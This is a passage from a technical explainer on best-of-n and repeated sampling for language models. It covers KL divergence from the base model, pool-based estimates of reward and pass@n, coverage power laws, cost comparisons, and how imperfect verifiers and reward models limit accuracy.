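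An operator who cares about the size of the improvement should do the same calculation in reward units. If a sample is worth drawing only when it raises the expected maximum reward by at least 0.01 standard deviations, the operator should draw about 40 samples from a Gaussian distribution but about 100 from an exponential one. All of these calculations set n before sampling starts, whereas adaptive stopping rules also use the scores observed so far.

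### Distance from the base model

Always choosing the highest score changes the distribution of responses that users see. Researchers usually measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right],$$

where p is the base model's distribution and q the new one. It is zero when the two are identical, and its unit is the nat. Many researchers treat a small divergence as a sign that the model has kept its other abilities.

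For best-of-n, most papers use the formula

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

To derive the formula, let u be a response's percentile among the base model's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n multiplies the probability density of that response by n u^(n−1). The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) log u. Among selected responses, log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula.

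The formula gives a divergence of 0.64 nats at n = 4, 3.17 at n = 64 and 4.55 at n = 256. Because the divergence grows only with log n, reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples, according to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which Stiennon and colleagues and others treated as exact, is only an upper bound. To see why, suppose all possible responses are laid end to end along a line from 0 to 1, in order of increasing score, each occupying a segment as long as its probability. Sampling from the model is then equivalent to picking a uniform random point and returning the response whose segment contains it, and best-of-n is equivalent to picking n such points and returning the response at the highest one. The KL divergence between the highest of n points and a single point is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Returning only the response discards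 the point's position within its segment, and discarding information can never increase a KL divergence.

Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, scored 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n samples are bad, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The true divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log 2 - h(2^{-n}), \qquad h(z) = -z\log z - (1-z)\log(1-z),$$

and since h is never negative, this never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. At n = 64 the usual formula gives 3.17.

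How much this matters depends on how often the model gives the same response more than once. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ at one in a billion, this is about 0.0001 nats at n = 256, so the formula is fine for long free-form text such as essays. If the highest-scoring response has probability ε, the true divergence levels off at log(1/ε) while the formula's value keeps growing. For ε = 0.1 the limit is 2.3 nats, which the formula's value exceeds from n = 27. Beirami and colleagues saw a clear gap between the formula and the true divergence by about n = 20 on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?"

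They propose an estimator for such cases. It needs only n and ε, where ε is now the base model's probability for the response that best-of-n selected:

$$\hat D = (1-\varepsilon)^n\left[\log n + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{n-1}{n}\right] + \big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over many runs, the estimate closely followed the true divergence in the examples tested. Its average is conjectured never to fall below the true value. Tens of thousands of numerical trials support this, but nobody has proved it.

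### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

Papers often compare best-of-n with RLHF by plotting reward or win rate against KL divergence. Plots that use the old formula place best-of-n too far to the right, so its true curve is at least as good as the published one at any given divergence.

Best-of-n is also close to the theoretical optimum on such plots. Gui and colleagues derive the highest win rate any policy can reach at a given divergence, assuming continuous scores. Best-of-n falls short of this maximum by less than one percentage point at n = 2, and the gap shrinks as n grows.

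That optimum is a mathematical ideal, and a model trained with reinforcement learning may be far from it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model against various reward models and found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. They advise against comparing methods by KL divergence, because a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward. For best-of-n, the reward model's score eventually rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. Gaussian tails would produce this pattern, although a straight line did not fit the whole curve well.

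KL divergence also doesn't account for compute. Reinforcement learning uses most of its compute during training, while best-of-n generates n responses for every request and needs at least roughly e^(D+1) samples to reach a divergence of D nats. Comparing methods at equal KL can therefore give a different ranking than comparing them at equal compute. Beirami and colleagues find that resampling until the score passes a threshold has a lower win rate than best-of-n at equal KL, but raises reward more for the same compute.

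Recent theory compares best-of-n with the ideal solution of KL-constrained reinforcement learning, which multiplies each response's probability by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly the score affects the probability. Earlier work showed that the two distributions converge for long responses if all tokens are independent. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends this result to Markov models, in which each token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text, with rewards that are sums of local terms. If n grows as e^(δm), where m is the number of tokens in the response and δ is the permitted divergence per token, the KL divergence between the two distributions, divided by m, tends to zero.

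This result is hard to use because the number of samples required grows exponentially with δ. For 500 tokens, a δ of 0.01 nats requires about 150 samples, but a δ of 0.1 nats requires about 5 × 10²¹. The total divergence between the two distributions may also keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the length. For a single-step output with continuous scores, the same paper shows that the two distributions are identical only if scores have a finite maximum and their distances below it are exponentially distributed, which rules out Gaussian scores.

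*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) covers a softer variant of best-of-n, which picks one of the n candidates with probability proportional to e^(βr). For any finite n, this variant stays closer to the base model than the ideal solution it approximates. An operator can therefore use the ideal solution's divergence as an upper limit on drift. None of these results shows that best-of-n takes less compute than a trained model at equal quality.

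### Measuring the curve from one pool of samples

The operator can estimate the reward at every n up to N from one pool of N responses per prompt. The WebGPT paper (Nakano et al.) sets out this method, and OpenAI also describes it.

1. Choose prompts that resemble real use, draw N responses to each, and score them all.
2. For each prompt, sort the scores from the lowest, r₍₁₎, to the highest, r₍N₎.
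3. For each n of interest, compute the weighted sum

$$\hat V(n) = \sum_{k=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{k-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, r_{(k)}.$$

4. Average the result over prompts, and compare the gain from each increase in n with its cost.

The weights come from counting the subsets of n responses that best-of-n could have drawn from the N available. The response in position k wins when the other n − 1 members of its subset all rank below it, which happens in "k − 1 choose n − 1" subsets. The sum is therefore the average result over all subsets, and its expected value equals the true V(n). To avoid very large numbers, one can start with a weight of n/N for the top response and multiply by (k − n)/(k − 1) when moving from position k to k − 1.

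The four explanations of the blue sky scored −0.9, 0.4, 1.4 and 2.1. At n = 1 the estimate is their mean, 0.75. At n = 2 there are six possible pairs. The higher score is 2.1 in three of them, 1.4 in two and 0.4 in one, so the estimate is (3 × 2.1 + 2 × 1.4 + 0.4)/6 = 1.58. At n = 3 the estimate is 1.93, and at n = 4 it is the highest score, 2.1.

When n equals the pool size N, only one subset exists, so the estimate is as noisy as a single run. A pool several times larger than the largest n gives steadier estimates. For error bars, the operator should resample whole prompts, because extra responses to one prompt give little information about other prompts. A pool of 256 responses per prompt covers every n in the earlier table, whereas separate runs would need 341 and give only one noisy estimate for each n.

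The pool gives no direct estimate for n above N, so Li, Qian and Mou extrapolate by fitting a Gaussian to the upper tail alone. If the tail is the top tenth of the scores, for example, dividing its standard deviation by 0.411 gives the standard deviation s of the underlying Gaussian, and subtracting 1.755s from the tail's mean gives the Gaussian's mean. The predicted reward for any n is the Gaussian's mean plus s times the expected maximum of n standard Gaussian draws. If the top tenth has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, then s is 0.73, the Gaussian's mean is 0.72, and the predicted reward at n = 1,000 is 0.72 + 0.73 × 3.24, or about 3.1.

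For a pool of m samples, the main part of the error provably shrinks in proportion to √(log n / m) if the tail is Gaussian. But a tenth of 100 samples is only ten scores, so a fit from a small pool is unreliable. Before relying on the method at n = 1,000, it is worth fitting the tail on 64 responses and comparing the prediction for n = 256 with a measured value.

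## Sampling until a verifier finds a correct answer

With a reliable verifier, such as a proof checker or a thorough test suite, best-of-n succeeds whenever at least one of the n candidates is correct. The share of problems for which this happens is called coverage, or pass@n. Without a reliable verifier, coverage is an upper limit on the success rate, and selection by majority vote or reward model usually falls well short of it.

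### Coverage on one problem

Let p be the probability that a single sample solves a given problem. All n independent samples fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If the chance p that a single sample is correct is 20%, ten samples include a correct answer 89% of the time. If p is 1%, ten samples include one only 9.6% of the time, and a 95% chance of getting one takes about 300 samples. For small p, reaching 95% takes roughly 3/p samples.

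With a reliable verifier, the operator can also draw candidates one at a time and stop at the first correct one. If each sample is correct with probability p and the operator gives up after n attempts, the expected number of samples is (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p. With a limit of ten, this is 4.5 samples at p = 20% but 9.6 at p = 1%. The savings therefore come from easy problems, while hard ones use nearly the whole allowance. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, simulated this policy on competitive programming problems, most of which the models never solved. The policy saved 5 to 25% of the budget with almost no loss of success. Because drawing candidates one at a time is slow, an operator who cares about latency may prefer to draw small batches.

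### Estimating coverage from a pool of samples

The operator doesn't know p, but can draw a pool of N samples, count the C correct ones, and compute

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}n} = 1-\frac{\binom{N-C}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

The fraction is the share of n-sample subsets that contain only wrong answers. The formula is the pool method described earlier for rewards, with a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Brown and colleagues take it from a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues. They compute it for each problem and then average over problems.

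Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and n is 3. Of the 120 subsets of three, 56 contain only wrong answers, so the estimated chance of at least one correct answer is 64/120, or 53.3%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the one-problem formula instead gives 48.8%. This method underestimates the chance on average, because (1 − p)ⁿ is convex in p, so errors in the estimated p raise its average. For large pools, multiplying (1 − n/i) over i from N − C + 1 to N avoids huge numbers when computing the fraction of subsets with only wrong answers. In the example, this is (1 − 3/9)(1 − 3/10) = 0.467.

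If the pool contains no correct answer, the estimate is zero at every n, but the problem may still be solvable. Zero successes in 100 samples is compatible with a p of up to about 3% at the 95% confidence level.

### Why coverage grows slowly across a benchmark

The one-problem formula badly overestimates coverage when applied to a benchmark's average solve rate. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics questions, 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. Iyengar gets 61% from the measured solve rates of the individual problems, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

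As a simpler case, suppose the model solves half the problems 53% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, which again averages 27%. After ten tries per problem, it has solved nearly all of the first half but under a tenth of the second, so coverage is 55%. Reaching 96% takes about 250 tries per problem, nearly all of them needed only for the hard half.

Real benchmarks have a continuous spread of difficulty. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, describe it with a Beta distribution, a two-parameter family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Average coverage then has a closed form:

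$$\text{coverage}(n)=1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+n)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where B is the Beta function and α and β are the distribution's parameters. Setting α = 0.33 and β = 0.89 reproduces both of the MATH figures, the 27% average and the 61% at ten tries. The same curve predicts 81% at 100 samples and 96% at 10,000. Brown and colleagues measured 82.9% and 98.4% for this model on the same problems. The difference at 10,000 amounts to about three problems out of 128. Under this curve, ten times as many samples only roughly halve the share of unsolved problems.

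### Coverage with up to 10,000 samples

Brown and colleagues' study from 2024 established how far coverage can rise. They used five tasks:

- 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions
- 128 problems from MATH
- 130 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check (MiniF2F-MATH)
- 140 competitive programming problems (CodeContests)
- the software issues in SWE-bench Lite

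They drew 10,000 samples per problem on the first four tasks and 250 on SWE-bench Lite, where each sample is a whole session of an agent reading and editing code.

Coverage rose on every task. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Some very weak models also improved a lot. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. The MATH check looks only at the final answer, so lucky guesses may account for part of that 57%. Sampling didn't help the Pythia models on CodeContests, where none of them solved any problems in 10,000 attempts.

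The researchers found that many of their curves roughly follow

$$\text{coverage}(n)\approx \exp(a\,n^{b}),$$

with a and b fitted separately for each model and task. Both are negative when coverage rises towards 100%. For SWE-bench Lite, a curve through the first and last measurements has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It predicts 26.9% at five attempts, where the measured figure is 29.6%. If the law held far outside the measured range, 90% coverage would take close to 900,000 attempts per issue. The fit is poor in places, most obviously for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Lean proofs.

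The coverage curves of models from the same family also had similar shapes when plotted against the logarithm of n, but were shifted sideways. Raising coverage from one level to another therefore takes about the same multiple of samples for each model in a family.

### Where the power law comes from

The chance of failing on any one problem falls exponentially with n, much faster than the fitted power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to problems with very low solve rates.

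For small p, the failure probability (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np). Suppose that near p = 0 the density of solve rates across the benchmark behaves like C p^(α−1), where C is now a constant. Averaging the failures over problems gives, for large n,

$$1-\text{coverage}(n)\;\approx\;\int_0^\infty C\,p^{\alpha-1}e^{-np}\,dp\;=\;C\,\Gamma(\alpha)\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where Γ is the gamma function. When coverage is near 100%, the unsolved share is almost equal to −log(coverage), so this is Brown and colleagues' law with b = −α. Put less formally, the problems still unsolved after n samples are mostly those with p below about 1/n, and their number shrinks only as a power of n. If solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, α is 1 and ten times as many samples leave a tenth as many problems unsolved. A smaller α means more nearly impossible problems and slower progress.

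Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in n requires a density of this form near zero. They tested the explanation on Pythia models and 128 MATH problems. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, while the average across problems followed a power law, and the measured solve rates had the required density near zero.

The power law doesn't hold if the tail has a different shape. If even the hardest problem has a solve rate above some minimum greater than zero, coverage eventually approaches 100% faster than any power law. If the model has no chance of solving some problems, coverage levels off below 100%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a statistical model of this second case, which gives a fraction of the problems a solve rate of exactly zero.

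More training seems to reduce the share of very hard problems. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds a power law in the number of samples at each training budget, and the slope is steeper for larger budgets. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) derives a similar law in a simplified linear model, where the hardest cases alone determine the exponent.

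One can also use this explanation to forecast coverage, by fitting a distribution to the number of successes on each problem and calculating the coverage curve from it instead of extrapolating the curve directly. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, this estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of extrapolation. In Iyengar's tests on real data, a related method used 32 samples per problem on MATH and CodeContests to forecast coverage up to 8,192 samples. Its average error was 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for an ordinary power-law fit, so the simpler power-law fit is a reasonable place to start.

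### What newer models have changed

Extra attempts help stronger models on fewer problems. SWE-rebench (2026), a leaderboard that regularly adds new software issues, ran each model five times on 57 issues from February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 34 issues every time and 40 at least once, so the number of attempts mattered for only six. It mattered for 18 with DeepSeek-V3.2, which solved 24 issues every time and 42 at least once.

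Training may be part of the reason. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers may mostly raise the probability of solutions the base model could already produce. That would raise single-attempt accuracy without adding much coverage.

Some benchmarks leave little room for improvement. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 solves 97.0% of that benchmark at $1.29 per issue. Iyengar counts 26 issues, out of the benchmark's 500, that none of 175 earlier agent systems had solved. If Vals AI ran all 500, Opus 5 failed on only about 15, so it must have solved at least 11 of those 26. Whether a problem is out of reach therefore depends partly on the model.

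On harder problems, coverage can grow more slowly than the logarithm of n. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI made 32 runs of GPT-5 on Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. Coverage rose with each doubling of the number of runs, from 29% to 35%, 39%, 43%, 45% and 46%. A hundred further attempts on each of ten unsolved problems produced no solution. Epoch AI guessed that coverage would level off below 50%, but noted that very slow growth without a ceiling would look the same.

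Switching to a different system added more solved problems than rerunning the same one. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison with web search, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved, while GPT-5's 32 runs added just one. Extra runs can still solve new problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten runs of the later GPT-5.4 on the harder Tier 4 solved 38% of the problems at least once, and one run solved a problem that no model had solved before.

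Open research problems show the same spread in an extreme form. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, with Lean checking every proof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two in one attempt each. Further attempts, with larger budgets and varied setups, raised the total to five. The model succeeded in 6 of 6 attempts on one problem, 4 of 4 on another, 2 of 4 on a third and 1 of 3 on each of the last two. Most of the other problems received two to five attempts each, 172 in all, without success. The further attempts raised total spending from roughly $20,000 to over $220,000. Most of that money went on problems that repeated attempts did not solve, even with a nearly perfect verifier.

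### A small model with many samples or a large one with few

Suppose one sample from a large model costs as much as r samples from a small one, and their solve rates on a problem are p_L and p_S. At equal cost, the small model has the better chance when

$$(1-p_S)^r < 1-p_L.$$

A model with 70 billion parameters uses about 8.75 times as many FLOPs per token as one with 8 billion. If the large model solves a problem in half of its samples, the small one needs to solve it in only 7.6% of its samples to match it for the same compute. Doubling the budget squares each model's probability of failing, so the same model is more likely to solve a given problem at every budget. Over a benchmark, the better model can change with the budget, because each model may be better on some of the problems.

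When Brown and colleagues compared the 8B and 70B Llama 3 models at equal FLOPs, the 8B model did better on MATH, GSM8K and the Lean proofs. The 70B model was almost always better on CodeContests, presumably because many of those problems were close to impossible for the 8B model.

Response length changes how many 8B samples fit in the budget for one 70B sample. Iyengar uses the same samples and counts the tokens each model generated. One 70B sample then uses as much of the budget as 7.8 samples from the 8B model on MATH and 10.7 on CodeContests. Averaged over budgets, always choosing the strongest model was about 12 percentage points worse than the best choice on MATH, but only about one point worse on CodeContests. Much of the loss on MATH came from budgets too small for even one 70B sample. For example, at a budget of four 8B samples, three 8B samples and a simulated verifier still reached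 36%.

The best choice of model also depends on the price per token. On CodeContests, the strongest model was the best choice if this price was the same for all models or grew only with the square root of model size.

Splitting the samples between two models has a limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same problems. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH have a correlation of 0.80. Iyengar measured a gain of 1.6 percentage points from mixing them, compared with the gain of about 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

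A developer who trains the model can plan for repeated sampling from the start. Roberts and colleagues choose the model's size, the amount of training data and the number of samples together, under fixed compute budgets for training and inference. The best choice is a much smaller model trained on far more data than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted their formulas to 106 models with at most 901 million parameters, using simple tasks, so the result is uncertain for large models on hard problems.

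### What repeated attempts cost

API prices are the most direct comparison for someone who buys model access. The table lists Brown and colleagues' figures alongside figures calculated from SWE-rebench. The two benchmarks differ in difficulty, so only rows from the same year are comparable.

| Year and benchmark | Model | Attempts | Issues solved | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $0.036 |
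| 2024, SWE-bench Lite | GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $0.13 |
| 2024, SWE-bench Lite | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $0.17 |
| 2026, SWE-rebench | Step-3.5-Flash | 5 | 71.9% | $0.70 |
| 2026, SWE-rebench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 65.3% | $1.12 |
| 2026, SWE-rebench | GPT-5.2 (medium) | 1 | 64.4% | $0.62 |
| 2026, SWE-rebench | gpt-oss-120b | 5 | 47.4% | $0.95 |

In both years, five attempts with a cheap model solved more issues for less money than one attempt with an expensive Claude model, though in 2026 the difference was only about four of 57 issues (71.9% versus 65.3%). But five attempts with gpt-oss-120b, another cheap model, cost more than one GPT-5.2 attempt and solved far fewer issues.

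The five-attempt figures again depend on tests that can identify a correct patch, which a developer fixing a new bug may not have. A single attempt with Step-3.5-Flash needs no such tests, and it solved 59.6% of the issues for $0.14 each, about an eighth of the price of Opus 4.6.

A cheaper model sometimes solves more tasks per attempt. Snorkel AI (2026) reports that on its own coding benchmark, MiniMax M3 solved 21.1% of tasks in a single attempt, at $0.09 of output tokens per task, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 18.1%, at $2.53. An operator should therefore compare current models on a single attempt before paying for more samples.

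## Limits set by an imperfect scorer

Most scorers accept some wrong answers or score them above correct ones. Extra samples can then stop improving accuracy or even lower it, while the operator still pays for them.

### Verifiers that accept some wrong answers

Suppose a verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability τ (its true-positive rate) and a wrong one with probability f (its false-positive rate). The system draws n candidates and returns an accepted one at random. If the verifier rejects them all, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure.

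Iyengar derives the success rate for this procedure. Let p again be the chance that a single sample is correct. A sample is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and the verifier accepts it, rightly or wrongly, with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). Picking an accepted candidate at random is equivalent to shuffling the candidates and taking the first one that passes. At least one of the n passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Because the candidates are independent, the first to pass is correct with probability a/s, however many failed before it. Multiplying the two gives

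$$S_n = \frac{a}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^n\big).$$

If 10% of samples are correct (p = 0.1), and the scorer accepts 95% of correct samples (τ = 0.95) and 5% of incorrect ones (f = 0.05), then 9.5% of all samples are both correct and accepted (a = 0.095), and 14% are accepted in total (s = 0.14). The success rate is therefore at most 0.095/0.14, or about 68%, however many samples are drawn.

| n | Coverage | Success with this verifier |
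|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 36% |
| 10 | 65% | 53% |
| 20 | 88% | 65% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 68% |

Twenty samples already reach 95% of the ceiling, so further samples can add little. False positives lower performance by about 3 percentage points at n = 5 but by 31 points at n = 50, compared with a verifier that has the same τ and never accepts a wrong answer.

The ceiling is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. As odds, it equals

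$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\tau}{f}.$$

In the example, this is 1/9 × 19, or about 2.1 correct answers for every wrong one. On a harder problem with p = 0.01, the same verifier has a ceiling of 16%. Raising the ceiling to 95% at p = 0.1 would require a false-positive rate of about 0.6%. If f is zero, the ceiling is 100% for any τ above zero, so a proof checker that accepts no invalid proofs but misses some valid ones only makes the search slower.

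Rejecting correct answers does more harm when there are few candidates. Iyengar tested a language model that judges software patches on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per issue, submitting only the patches that the judge rated above 0.5 lowered the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt. His planning method used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

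### Gaps in unit tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured false positives on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming tasks. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide whether a solution was correct. They drew at least 200 samples per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

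Solutions that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some models, a solution that passed was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked answer from GPT-4o, so those models cannot match GPT-4o at any n with these tests.

Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for returning a wrong solution. A correct solution earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost up to 8, and returning nothing earned 0. With a 4-point penalty, the best number of attempts was at most 5 for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, even with free compute. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to attempt the tasks at all.

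The optimal number of attempts is low because tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing solution is more likely to be wrong. The effect varied among models. For the Code Llama models, false positives rose only slowly with n, so many more attempts were worthwhile when errors did little harm. People wrote the tests, and the study doesn't show how tests written by a language model would perform.

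The same tests can also miss a larger share of a better model's errors. In Iyengar's analysis of 17 models on HumanEval, the share of wrong solutions that passed the original tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding about weaker models, because strong models produce few wrong solutions. If a model is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong solutions pass, it produces about 5 wrong passing solutions for every 85 correct ones. A model that is right 10% of the time produces about 11 for every 85, even if only 1.5% of its wrong solutions pass.

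An operator who changes the language model should therefore measure the verifier's error rates again. If the verifier is a reward model, adjusting its acceptance threshold may be enough. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. The pattern disappeared when Iyengar set a separate threshold for each language model so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

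### Selecting the highest score

Voting and reward models also fail to turn much of the coverage gained from extra samples into correct final answers. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 samples per MATH problem, coverage rose by 15.5 percentage points, but the largest improvement among their voting and reward-model methods was less than one point, from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Accuracy can also fall, as Gao and colleagues showed in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they selected more strongly for a smaller model's score, the large model's score first rose and then fell. Researchers call this reward over-optimization or reward hacking.

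Yano and colleagues explain the decline for problems with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds only if the best-scoring correct response scores higher than every wrong one. With large n, the result depends on the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and wrong responses.

Suppose the scores of correct responses are Gaussian with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong responses are Gaussian with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If correct responses have the higher mean but wrong ones have the larger spread, the earlier √(2 log n) approximation puts the two maxima level when

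$$\mu_c+\sigma_c\sqrt{2\log n}=\mu_w+\sigma_w\sqrt{2\log n}.$$

Solving for n gives the turnover scale

$$n^{*}=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

For example, suppose correct responses score 1.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. Then n* = exp(1.5²/(2 × 0.5²)) = e^4.5, or about 90.

This is a leading-order scale, not the n with the highest accuracy. The exact accuracy of highest-score selection is

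$$P_n = n\,p\;\mathbb{E}\big[H(Y)^{n-1}\big],$$

where Y is the score of a random correct response and H(y) is the probability that any single response scores below y. If half of all responses are correct, accuracy rises from 50% at n = 1 to 73% at n = 4 and peaks at about 76% near n = 11. It has already fallen to 69% at n = 90, and at n = 1,000 it is 51%, barely better than a single sample.

The peak comes early because responses scoring 2.7 are the most likely to be correct, at 79%, and the best of 11 samples typically scores close to 2.7. Only 60% of responses scoring 4.5 are correct. Yano and colleagues report that n* agreed well with the best n in their synthetic tests, but in this example n* is about eight times too large.

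The turnover scale is also very sensitive to the estimated spreads. Lowering σ_w from 1.5 to 1.3 in the example raises n* from 90 to about 268,000.

Best-of-2 is more accurate than a single sample whenever a random correct response outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. Reward models are trained for this pairwise accuracy, but it doesn't determine whether the top-scoring response is likely to be correct when n is large. If the scores of correct responses have the larger spread, accuracy approaches 100% as n grows. Even then, the failure rate falls only as a power of n (ignoring slower-changing factors), whereas with a perfect verifier it falls exponentially on each problem.

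### A stopping rule that needs no labels

Yano and colleagues turn this theory into a stopping rule. After each score, the system fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores so far. It treats the component with the higher mean as the correct responses and the other as the wrong ones. Sampling stops when the component with the lower mean has the larger spread and the estimated n* is no greater than the number of samples drawn. The system always draws at least 32 samples, because the approximation is poor below that.

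They tested it on 2,878 combinations of problem and language model, with 10,000 stored responses for each. The table gives their results for four reward models and a planned n of 8,192.

| Reward model | Accuracy without stopping | Accuracy with stopping | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.31% | 37.29% | 27.6% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.51% | 37.56% | 21.0% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.45% | 39.37% | 27.9% |
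| Ai2 Llama-3.1-8B | 34.32% | 35.01% | 32.0% |

At a planned n of 256, the rule saved 13% to 21% and lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Using a smaller fixed n is a simple alternative. With the first reward model in the table, cutting n from 8,192 to 4,096 halves the number of samples and lowers accuracy by 0.2 points.

The rule only partly prevents over-optimization. On problems where the 1.7-billion-parameter reward model caused over-optimization, accuracy at n = 8,192 was 3.7% without the rule and 7.9% with it, but stopping at 32 samples would have given 15.8%.

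The theory also seems to predict more decline than occurs in practice. In 71% of cases, correct responses had the higher mean score and wrong ones had the larger spread, yet average accuracy kept rising up to 8,192 samples with all four reward models. One reason may be that accuracy often starts to fall only beyond that range. Another may be that many of the measured score distributions have their longer tail on the low side. If the extra spread in wrong responses' scores consists of very low scores, it doesn't make those responses more likely to be selected.

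The rule can also treat wrong responses as correct. Wrong responses had the higher average score in 11% of cases. Stopping early does harm mainly when the scores of correct responses are also more spread out, which happened in only 1.4%. Requiring a gap of at least one point between the two average scores would reduce that share to 0.4%.

### The dispute over whether best-of-n is near-optimal

Theorists disagree about whether picking the highest-scoring response makes good use of n samples and a flawed reward model. Three papers co-authored by Adam Block reach different conclusions because they measure different things.

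In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure success by the expected true reward and assume that the reward model has a small average squared error on typical responses. Under this assumption, best-of-n can fall short of the best possible method even with the best choice of n. They propose a more complicated variant that does not get worse as n grows, because it penalizes χ² divergence from the base model. But in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) report that well-tuned best-of-n mostly beat this variant in practice, either giving better results or needing fewer samples.

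Sriraman and Block measure success by the win rate against the base model. They argue that squared error and expected reward are the wrong measures for most reward models, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not which response wins, and developers usually have only pairwise comparisons to train on. They assume that the reward model has a small pairwise error ε, which is roughly how often it misjudges which of two typical responses is better.

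They compare best-of-n with an arbitrary better policy q. Up to a constant factor, the win rate of best-of-n falls short of q's by at most

$$n\,\varepsilon\log\tfrac1\varepsilon \;+\; \mathcal{E}_{M}(q\,\|\,p),\qquad M=\frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon)},$$

where p is now the base model's distribution and 𝓔_M is the average of max(q/p − M, 0) over the base model's responses. The first term grows with n because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as it is under the base model, so it can multiply the reward model's errors by up to n. The second term shrinks with n because more samples make it easier to find responses that q favors and the base model rarely produces.

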